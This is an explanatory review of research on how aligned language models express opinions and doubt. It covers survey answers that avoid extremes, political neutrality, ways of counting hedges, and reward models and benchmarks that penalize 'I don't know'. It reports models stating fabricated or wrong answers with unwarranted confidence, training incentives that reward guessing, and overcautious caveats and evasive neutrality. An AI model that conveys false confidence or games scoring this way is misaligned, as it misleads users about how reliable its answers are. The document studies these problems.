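Recent models avoid the ends of a scale when they answer surveys in place of people. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a Lithuanian survey that asked 263 employees 68 questions on subjects such as work performance and attitudes to change. They gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, occupation and length of service, and asked each model to answer as each employee would.

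| Respondent | Answers at either end of the scale | Answers at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27% | 21% |
| Median of 47 models | 3% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 45% |

The lack of extreme answers may partly reflect how little could be inferred about each employee from the profiles, so it may be weaker evidence of moderation than it looks. Suppose that a third of employees with a given profile would answer 1, a third 3 and a third 5. A model that minimizes its average error would answer 3 for all of them. It would give no extreme answers, although two-thirds of the employees would. The profiles in this survey were poor guides to people's answers. A statistical model that used them predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the overall distribution of other people's answers did.

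Another part of the study supports this explanation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested fourteen "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for every point on the scale. Averaged over all respondents, these probabilities were much closer to the human distribution than the single answers obtained by rounding. The decision models assigned some probability to extreme answers, but most of those extremes disappeared when the probabilities for each person were reduced to a single answer.

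Ignorance doesn't fully explain the narrow range of answers, though. When ordinary chat models answered for the same person many times, their answers varied far less than they should have, given such weak profiles. Newer models also gave a narrower range than older ones, but this comparison was exploratory and the difference could be due to chance. The study didn't compare base and aligned versions, so it can't show whether post-training causes the narrow range.

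In studies comparing base and aligned models, alignment shifts some answers toward one end of the scale instead of simply moving them all toward the middle. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gave matched base and aligned models questionnaires about values and personality. Because base models can't reliably write down a rating, it used the probabilities that both versions assigned to the numbered options. Scores for benevolence, concern for all people and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. On a five-point scale, that would move a neutral answer almost to "agree".

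Ratings of other people show a similar effect. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave short descriptions of invented people to eleven base and aligned models and to survey participants in Germany and the United States. In one task, respondents rated how close they could imagine being to a person, from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". The German participants gave lower ratings to unemployed people and to Muslims. The aligned 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave unemployed people its most positive ratings, and some models rated people from Syria higher than people from Poland or Ukraine.

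Weeber and colleagues found this tendency toward socially approved answers to be particularly strong in aligned models. The base models gave many unusable answers, such as several ratings at once, which weakens the comparison, but the results fit the questionnaire scores. Models became more favourable toward kindness and tolerance after post-training. They would have become more lukewarm if post-training made them moderate about everything. Aligned models therefore seem to be moderate only on some subjects.

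### Political positions

On political questions, average positions can make base models look more moderate than they are. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three base models and their aligned versions on a scale based on a large survey of American voters. The base models were mostly near the centre, and the aligned versions were close to the average for strong Democrats. From these averages alone, post-training seems to have turned moderates into partisans.

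But an average near the centre can also come from strong answers that cancel out. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measures how extreme a respondent's answers are by their average distance from the midpoint. If each answer $x_i$ is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the extremeness of $n$ answers is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - 0.5|$$

On a five-point scale, someone who answers 1, 5, 1 and 5 has an average of 3 and an extremeness of 0.5, the highest possible. Someone who answers 3 every time has the same average and an extremeness of 0.

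The base models in the voter study may have been closer to the first of these respondents. These models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the aligned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) likewise found that base models scored near the centre on average, but their answers were often incoherent or contradictory. A base model may therefore score near the centre because it has no stable position.

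*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that post-training moved models to the left, but even the most biased models were well short of the extremes of its political map. This is compatible with the result for American voters, since a typical strong Democrat doesn't give the most left-wing answer to every question.

Aligned models also decline to take a side more often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models' political stances using politicians' social media posts, and found these shares of neutral answers:

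| Model family | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Post-training can thus make neutral answers more common and the remaining answers lean more consistently to one side. Averaging all the answers into one survey score would hide the increase in neutral answers, and counting only the neutral answers would miss the shift in the others.

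An answer that takes no explicit side can still show a lean in its tone. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) scored the sentiment of models' answers to questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutrally worded questions, the gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 for three base models and 0.184 for their aligned versions. On questions about the negative aspects of the candidates' policies, the gap was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the aligned versions. These models are now old. Differences between the two men's records might partly explain a gap in sentiment, but they don't explain why it was wider after post-training, because they would apply equally to both versions of a model.

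In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic's test gives a model the same task from two opposing sides, such as arguing for each party's health policy, and compares the quality of the answers. OpenAI's test counts an answer as biased if the model presents a political opinion as its own or amplifies a user's charged language. Two equally strongly worded essays could do well on Anthropic's test, so even-handedness doesn't require mild wording. A model could also use mild wording and still give one side better arguments.

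### Fairness or evasion?

One argument for neutrality is that a single model serves millions of people, so even a slight lean in its answers could reach far more of them than any columnist's opinion. Many political disputes also depend on values, and a model that declares a winner would be presenting a preference as information. An answer that covers both sides can also be more useful than a verdict. In Lake and colleagues' comparison, for instance, the aligned model's two-sided answers gave readers arguments to assess.

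Critics can reply that some questions have correct answers, however many people dispute them. A model can reasonably describe several views on whether a town should have built a bridge, but if the bridge opened in 1932, giving equal space to people who deny it would mislead the reader. A model that learns to soften its wording whenever a topic is controversial may therefore become vague about facts that the evidence has settled.

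Neutrality is hardest to defend when the text is supposed to express the user's own opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of these relied on it heavily. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them.

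The comparison isn't fully random, because people chose how much to use the model. Those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Also, another language model judged which essays were neutral. But people who used the model only for advice or information wrote essays much like those of the group without access, which suggests that the neutral conclusions came largely from letting the model write the text.

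Models don't always make writing more neutral, either. When they revised the student essays on self-driving cars, they tended to make the essays more supportive of the technology, including some that had argued against it.

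## Do aligned models hedge more than base models and people?

Whether aligned models hedge more than other writers depends on what counts as a hedge. The word can cover four kinds of remark:

| Kind | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge about a fact | "The bridge probably opened in 1932." | Weakens one claim |
| Politeness hedge | "Perhaps you were a little hard on the engineers." | Softens a criticism the speaker may not doubt at all |
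| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI and can't inspect the bridge." | Warns about the source |
| Statement of complexity | "Bridge safety is a complex issue." | Calls the whole question difficult |

A reader can see from "probably" which claim to check, in this case the date, but the remark about complexity is no help with this because it would fit almost any answer on the subject. A model could hedge about facts less often than people do and remark on complexity more often, and a count that combines the two might show no difference.

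### Counting from a word list

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this for four aligned models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. The models judged 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model gave a verdict and explained it in a paragraph. The researchers then counted these words in the explanations:

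| Type | Words on the list |
|---|---|
| Hedges | "seem" and "appear" in any form, "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" |
| Boosters | "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably", "absolutely" |

The score is the difference between the two counts per 100 words:

$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

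A negative score means hedges outnumber boosters. The program skips a listed word if any of the three words before it is a negation such as "not", "no", "never" or "n't", so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

Suppose someone asks whether they can drive a van over an old bridge, and a model gives this 40-word answer:

> No, it may be closed to vans today. It probably opened in 1932 and isn't clearly strong enough for one. Pedestrians may cross it. You might want to call the council, as I'm not an engineer. Bridge safety is complex.

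| Words | The program's count | A careful reader's count |
|---|---|---|
| "may be closed" | skipped, because of "No" | hedge about a fact |
| "probably opened" | hedge | hedge about a fact |
| "isn't clearly strong enough" | skipped, because of "isn't" | hedge about a fact |
| "may cross" | hedge | permission |
| "might want to call" | hedge | polite advice |
| "I'm not an engineer" | not on the list | disclaimer |
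| "Bridge safety is complex" | not on the list | statement of complexity |

The program counts three hedges and no boosters, for a score of −7.5. The reader also counts three hedges about facts, but the totals match by coincidence, since only "probably" appears in both counts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their program treats every use of a word alike and only partly catches longer phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Before settling on their word list, they manually checked 200 randomly chosen uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which can sound cautious. They found no real hedges, and about two-thirds of the uses were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", so they left these words out.

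Leaving these words off the list could easily have affected the results, because the measured differences were small. The explanations sounded more confident by 0.082 points when another model had retold the posts in the third person. That equals one fewer hedge, or one more booster, in about every twelve 100-word explanations. The excluded words occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words, so if they had been on the list, a modest change in their use could have hidden the effect or produced a false one.

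### Counting with a judge

Researchers can also give a language model a definition of hedging and have it find the passages that fit. The model can distinguish wording that gives permission from wording that expresses doubt, and can recognize when a passage calls an issue complex without using any word on a list of hedges.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a related quality, conversational receptiveness, which means showing that one is willing to engage with a view one doesn't share. Hedging is one sign of it, along with acknowledging the other person's view and stressing points of agreement. In one example, the speaker dislikes a poem that another person likes. The speaker can say "I can understand why you like the poem" before mentioning its flaws, or can say "I think the poem is bad, and you are wrong to like it." A program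 that counted "I think" as a hedge would find one in the ruder answer.

Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna score texts on features of this kind, then weighted the features to fit people's ratings of receptiveness in 2,860 texts. The combined score correlated with the ratings at 0.48 (about 23% of the variation), compared with 0.34 (about 12%) for a software package that counts words. These figures are for receptiveness as a whole, and either method might do better or worse on hedges alone.

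A judge can also mistake a polite tone for a change in content. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong. The rewrites were more receptive and kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored much higher on automated measures of "social sycophancy", which are supposed to detect undue deference to the user. A judge that counts expressions of doubt could similarly count hedges that are only there for politeness.

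Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found an error of this type when they let models answer freely and had a judge sort the answers by whom they blamed. In a small sample that two people also sorted, the judge labeled 40% of the answers as having no verdict, while the people labeled 15% and 19% that way. The researchers suspect that the judge misclassified hedged judgments and practical advice as refusals to judge.

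Word counts and judges can also give different impressions of how tentative a model is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the reasoning that three models wrote before their verdicts. QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words. A judge then looked for serious reconsideration and was told not to count "maybe" or "possibly" unless the model also analysed an alternative. It found serious reconsideration in 14.0% of QwQ-32B's reasoning texts, the lowest share of the three, and in 50.0% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

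### Hesitation in argumentative essays

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, used a judge to compare 225 argumentative texts by people and models. Experts wrote a third of them for publications such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote another third on Medium or in *Real Life Magazine*. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest in answer to questions based on the experts' topics. All the human texts date from before November 2022, to exclude any that people might have written with a chatbot's help.

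Bakhshi distinguishes "genuine" markers of a writer's stance from "performed hesitancy". A genuine marker indicates how likely a claim is ("probably"), what it is based on ("judging by the biopsy results") or what kind of evidence supports it ("we measured"). Performed hesitancy sounds uncertain but gives none of this information. It may call a subject complex without explaining why ("deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers") or mention a condition or perspective without specifying it ("It depends on how one defines causation").

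The judge checked every sentence for each type of marker. The averages were:

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded markers per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Grounded markers for each performed one | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Texts that end in unresolved doubt | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

Performed hesitancy was about twice as common in the models' texts as in the experts' or the non-experts'. The models' rate of grounded markers fell between those of the two human groups. The combined rate for both kinds of marker was 34.0 per 100 sentences for experts and 35.6 for models, so the difference in performed hesitancy would not be visible from the total alone.

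Much of the increase seems to come from unspecified conditions and perspectives. Model texts contained about 12 performed markers each, and expert texts about 5. Remarks about complexity accounted for an average of 7.33 of these in model texts and 4.63 in expert texts. The rest were unspecified conditions or perspectives, averaging between four and five per model text and fewer than one per expert text.

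The third row of the table divides one average by the other. Bakhshi instead reports a ratio with an extra 1 in the denominator:

$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon_g}{\varepsilon_p + 1}$$

Here $\varepsilon_g$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the numbers of grounded and performed markers per sentence. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it is so much larger than $\varepsilon_p$ that performed markers barely affect the ratio. Doubling $\varepsilon_p$ from 0.057 to 0.114 lowers the ratio by only 5%. The models score 0.217 on this measure and the non-experts 0.172, although the models used about twice as many performed markers. Dividing the average $\varepsilon_g$ by the average $\varepsilon_p$, without adding 1, puts the models last.

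The labels "genuine" and "performed" describe a phrase's form, and a phrase of either form can be sincere or empty. In a philosophy essay, "It depends on how one defines causation" may be an important point, and the next sentence may supply the definitions. "May" counts as grounded even if the writer has no reason for choosing it. The grounded category also includes "certainly" and "clearly", which are boosters on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list, so its rate doesn't measure hedging alone. Bakhshi did not systematically test the judge's labels against human ones.

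The comparison is also uneven because the prompt told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers had no such instructions. A model can satisfy a request for uncertainty just by remarking that a question is difficult, so the prompt may have produced some of the performed hesitancy, and perhaps the unresolved endings too. Bakhshi thinks it more likely that the instruction encouraged grounded markers and suppressed performed ones, in which case the gap would be wider in ordinary use. Both explanations are guesses, because the models wrote no essays without the instruction.

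The gap may also arise because essayists usually choose subjects they have something to argue about, while the models had to answer assigned questions. Editing is a less likely explanation. Medium lets people publish without an editor, yet the non-experts' texts had almost the same density of performed hesitancy as the experts'.

Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models and concluded that the pattern is general. The samples were small, with 12 texts from Gemini and 13 from Claude, so the study could have missed real differences.

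### Hedging by subject

All of Bakhshi's topics were debatable, and models might hedge less on settled questions. An automated audit can look for such patterns by testing many topics, but some topics will produce few hedges by chance, so a pattern it finds may not be real.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often this happens. In one of their tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for topics on which GPT-4o mini answers without using any word from a list of hedges. The researchers tried several ways of searching and retested every proposed pattern on 100 new prompts. The averages per run were:

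| Search method | Patterns proposed | Patterns confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o mini about its own habits | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Spreading prompts evenly over fixed topics | 1.9 | 0 |
| Repeating prompts on fewer topics | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Choosing unusual prompts in light of earlier answers | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Keeping a full log and planning each round from it | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| DISCO, the researchers' own method | 12.0 | 11.7 |

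GPT-4o mini's account of its own hedging was thus a poor guide to its behaviour. Sampling a fixed set of topics was no better.

DISCO tests each proposed pattern on batches of 20 prompts. Each batch yields a p-value, $p$, which DISCO turns into a score:

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5. DISCO multiplies the scores from successive batches, so two such results give 25. The final score a pattern needs to pass depends on how many patterns the audit has tested. In the basic form of the rule, if an audit tests 30 patterns and allows 10% false findings, the required score is 300 for a pattern that passes alone, or 30 each for ten patterns that pass together.

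Even a confirmed difference in hedging can mislead if it is measured by whether an answer contains any hedge, because longer answers are more likely to contain one. Suppose a model uses an average of one hedge per 100 words, placed at random. About 82% of its 20-word answers will have no hedges, compared with about 5% of its 300-word answers. Questions with settled answers, such as the capital of France, often need only a few words. A model could therefore seem more confident on settled subjects while hedging at the same rate per word.

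The reasoning texts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied offer some evidence that models' caution depends on the subject. The models' verdicts agreed on 81.7% of conflicts where they did little rethinking, but on only 24.6% where they did a lot. Disagreement among models is a rough sign that a case is open to dispute, so the models seem to have rethought disputed cases more. This rethinking came before the verdict and may not appear as hedges in the explanation users read.

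### How the setting changes the comparison

The wording of a request also affects how far a model commits itself. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a Reddit post with no instructions, the judge found no verdict in 21.0% of the answers, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% in two other formats that asked for one. The judge probably overcounted the answers without a verdict when there were no instructions, as it did in the sample that people checked. But even if the true share was closer to 8%, it was several times higher than when the prompt asked for a verdict.

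How the user told the story had a smaller effect. Adding a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" made the explanations slightly more tentative, while adding one in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong made them slightly more confident. All these changes were below 0.05 points per 100 words.

None of these experiments included base models, so they can't separate the effects of post-training from habits the models had before it. Lin and colleagues' token comparison suggests that post-training adds refusals and closing reminders, but it could easily miss a rise in words such as "probably" and "perhaps".

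The comparisons with people don't show that models generally hedge more about facts. In essays, models used fewer grounded markers than experts but more than non-experts, and in the persuasion experiment they hedged less than people. The best evidence that models hedge more comes from essays whose prompt asked for uncertainty, where models more often said that an issue was complex or depended on conditions they didn't specify.

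Politeness hedges are harder to compare because word lists count them together with expressions of real doubt, and the available judge scores measure overall courtesy. Disclaimers depend heavily on instructions, since a developer or user can ask for them or forbid them. A rate measured with one prompt may not hold for the same model in another product.

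## Does training reward or punish expressed doubt?

Some parts of post-training teach caution, but others may discourage expressed doubt. This may be why an assistant can end an answer about an old bridge with a warning to consult an engineer, yet get the opening date wrong without a "perhaps". Lin and colleagues found that "Sorry", "cannot" and the start of "Remember" were among the words that shifted in aligned models, and OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward epistemic humility. However, raters may choose the answer that sounds surer, reward models can learn that preference from them, and many tests score "I don't know" no higher than a mistake. Developers also write rules about how their models should express uncertainty, but the training doesn't necessarily enforce them.

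### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference against doubt in the paired answers behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained a hedge or a booster:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| With a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

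Hedges and boosters were both slightly more common in the rejected texts. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters would have chosen about 47% of the texts with a hedge. In direct comparisons, they picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with boosters. They also picked plain texts more often than texts with boosters, so they weren't rewarding displays of certainty.

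Zhou and colleagues call this a bias against uncertainty, but the counts can't show what caused it. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may also have contained worse information. Raters who cared only about the information would then have rejected more of them.

Assertive wording can also raise an answer's rating by making its mistakes harder to notice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hosking and colleagues, in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. This was true whether the researchers changed the assertiveness themselves or measured it in existing answers. A rater who misses an error may choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one without disliking hedges.

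### What reward models score

Even a slight preference matters if a reward model exaggerates it. Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model with questions about capital cities and replies that used 30 common expressions. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with boosters 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86. A 5.89-point lead means the plain reply would win more than 99% of comparisons with the hedged one, by the formula given earlier. The raters were far less one-sided, but they judged more varied texts, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

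Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models score answers that state their confidence as a number. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to one copy of an answer and "Confidence: 2" to an otherwise identical copy, with a prompt that explained the scale. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, even when the test data marked the answer as the worse of a pair.

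Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant model and four more recent ones, including the leader of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is …") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …"). If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the added doubt, a reward model that can do the task should produce scores in this order:

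$$r(C) \geq r(C+U) \geq r(I+U) \geq r(I)$$

A wrong answer should therefore score higher with the hedge than without it, but all five models significantly favoured the unhedged version. When only the correct answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

Removing a reward model's penalty on hedges doesn't seem to make it worse at recognizing good answers. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal state that distinguished hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Each model then favoured direct answers on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers on the rest. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

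Rewarding other qualities, such as politeness, may also increase hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), a study of harmful advice, includes a harmless comparison set of 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair give sound advice, and the label marks the politer one as better. The politer answers averaged 37% more hedge words (6.05 against 4.43), but they were also 29% longer, so they had only about 6% more hedges per token. The pattern doesn't hold in every pair. In the example the paper prints, the less polite answer is full of words like "might", "generally" and "usually", while the politer one offers thanks and sympathy.

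Puri and Prakash then trained a reward model on these pairs. On a separate set of answers, the correlation between differences in its scores and differences in hedge counts rose from 0.07 to 0.26, although the labels covered only politeness. Length and warmth could explain part of the rise, because the politer answers also differed in both. The experiment suggests that a developer who rewards courtesy may accidentally reward hedges too. It doesn't show that developers usually do so. The original reward model had picked the politer answer in only 40% of pairs.

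A preference for length could have a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that models can write longer answers when they are less certain, because they hedge and qualify more.

These results don't contradict the penalty that Fein and colleagues found, because the hedges were different. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt, while the "might" in "you might try drinking more water" only softens advice. Training could discourage the first kind of hedge and encourage the second.

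### How automated judges treat hedges

Language models that act as judges can penalize hedges too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 answers to factual questions and added boosters or hedges without changing the facts. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and had to decide whether it was correct. The judges accepted these shares of the correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

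| Judge | No marker | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers, but GPT-4o and the small Llama model rejected many correct answers because they were hedged. GPT-4o also rejected 88.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, compared with 82.1% when they weren't. This was because it was more inclined to reject any hedged answer, not because it was better at finding errors.

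Human judges were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%), even though some of the added hedges were strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named a television character. A strict grader might treat that as declining to answer. The judges had the reference answer, so they didn't need to rely on tone. Raters who compare open-ended answers without a reference may still be influenced by tone.

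A penalty for hedging can reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model won 58.6% of comparisons with a weaker one. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8%.

These judges are from 2023 and 2024, but later work also finds an effect of tone. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and tested several judges with three prompts. With the baseline prompt, the probability of a judge choosing the assertive answer rose by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the judge. The increase was 0.08 to 0.14 with another prompt and 0.02 or less with the third. Developers can therefore remove much of this bias by changing a judge's instructions.

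### Calibration before and after post-training

If training punishes doubt, aligned models should be more confident than the models they come from. The best-known evidence is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which found that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy and that post-training made the match worse. Leng and colleagues cite the report among the evidence that training on human feedback makes models overconfident, possibly by sharpening their probabilities. But the report measured the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, and the model's wording could have changed in a different way.

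Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of answers from three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one trained by imitation and one trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and asked them to explain their reasoning, express their certainty or both. The base and imitation-trained versions used more hedges than boosters, but the version trained with human feedback did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

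This is direct evidence that post-training can make a model's wording more confident, and it suggests that reinforcement learning is the stage responsible. However, the models are old, and the result mostly concerns answers to prompts that invited such markers. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of answers from the study's nine deployed models contained any.

Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence instead, by asking models to rate their answers from 0 to 10. Their measure of calibration, the *expected calibration error*, sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

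$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 at 50% and gets 20 right. The first group has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

The researchers compared versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained only by imitation with versions that also had reinforcement learning from a reward model. They write that reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral, it rose in five of six tests where the model answered without showing its reasoning, though never by more than 0.02.

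Llama's results on school mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning, show how a model can become more confident and better calibrated at once:

| | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.437 | 0.257 |
| Average stated confidence (estimated) | 98.5% | 99.6% |

The last row adds the error to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every group. The error fell because Llama got more answers right, not because it expressed more doubt. By the same estimate, its average stated confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have raised stated confidence only slightly, because it was already very high after the imitation stage. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it isn't clear how much the imitation stage had added.

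### Why a test can reward guessing

Raters and reward models aren't the only possible cause of overconfidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers optimize models to do well on tests, and that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

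$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Admitting ignorance scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 40 if it admits ignorance on the other 60, and 55 on average if it guesses.

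The incentive changes if errors cost points. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, answering pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it would average −0.2 points, so it should decline. On the 100-question test, the model that guesses would now average −80 points, while the model that declines to guess would still score 40.

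*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses an equivalent rule for training. The penalty for an error is $\lambda$ points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 3 again gives a threshold of 0.75. The paper suggests penalties of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which give thresholds of 0.5 and about 0.99. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers has no penalty for errors, so it encourages guessing, as the tests do.

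Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards instead of adding more tests for false statements. Partial credit alone may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names WildBench, which scores answers to real users' questions out of ten, as the only major benchmark that gives some credit for uncertainty. Yet WildBench's guidelines imply that "I don't know" would score lower than a fair answer with minor fabrications.

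This argument explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but it explains little about how the model words the answer. A grader that checks only the year gives "I think it is 1932" and "It is 1932" the same score, even if it awards 1 point for a correct year and deducts 3 for a wrong one. The penalty can teach a model when to decline, but it doesn't reward the model for hedging uncertain answers and stating well-founded ones plainly. Example answers and raters' preferences can then determine the wording. If the grader is a language model that marks down hedges, as GPT-4o did, the plain version will score higher whether or not the answering model has good grounds for it.

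### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and neither company asks for confidence in every answer. In its Model Spec, OpenAI has ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Leaving aside "no answer", this is the order Fein and colleagues say a reward model should follow. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

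Both documents discourage empty hedges, but OpenAI's ranking depends on whether the answer is right, while Anthropic's rule depends on how sure the model is. If a model consistently gives the same wrong year for a bridge's opening, stating that year without a hedge comes last in OpenAI's ranking but satisfies Anthropic's rule. The two standards often lead to the same answer, because a model that can't check the year has only its own confidence to go by.

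A written rule affects a model only through the training that implements it. OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT suggests that instructions to raters can have a strong effect, perhaps stronger than the company wanted. But a reward model that scores an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged one works against both documents. These studies used openly available reward models, so it isn't known whether the companies' own have the same fault.

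### Is the assistant a "polite liar"?

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that confident fabrication is a structural result of training on human feedback. On this view, raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalize "I don't know", so models learn to sound informed whether or not they are. In one example, a model without access to a clock gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologizes when the user objects. Despite the title, DeVilling describes this behavior as bullshit rather than lying, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense that the speaker is indifferent to whether a claim is true.

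DeVilling also argues that calibration wouldn't solve the problem, because a well-calibrated model could still state its doubtful answers as plain facts.

The essay relies on examples and earlier studies, and some later evidence supports it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers had no hedge. The study also included questions with essential information missing. "When did the bridge open?" would be such a question if nobody had said which bridge. When models answered these questions, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, but only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information.

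In the same study, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. This is also evidence against the idea that models are equally confident throughout, since the two rates would be similar if hedging were unrelated to accuracy. However, the figures don't measure the models' own confidence.

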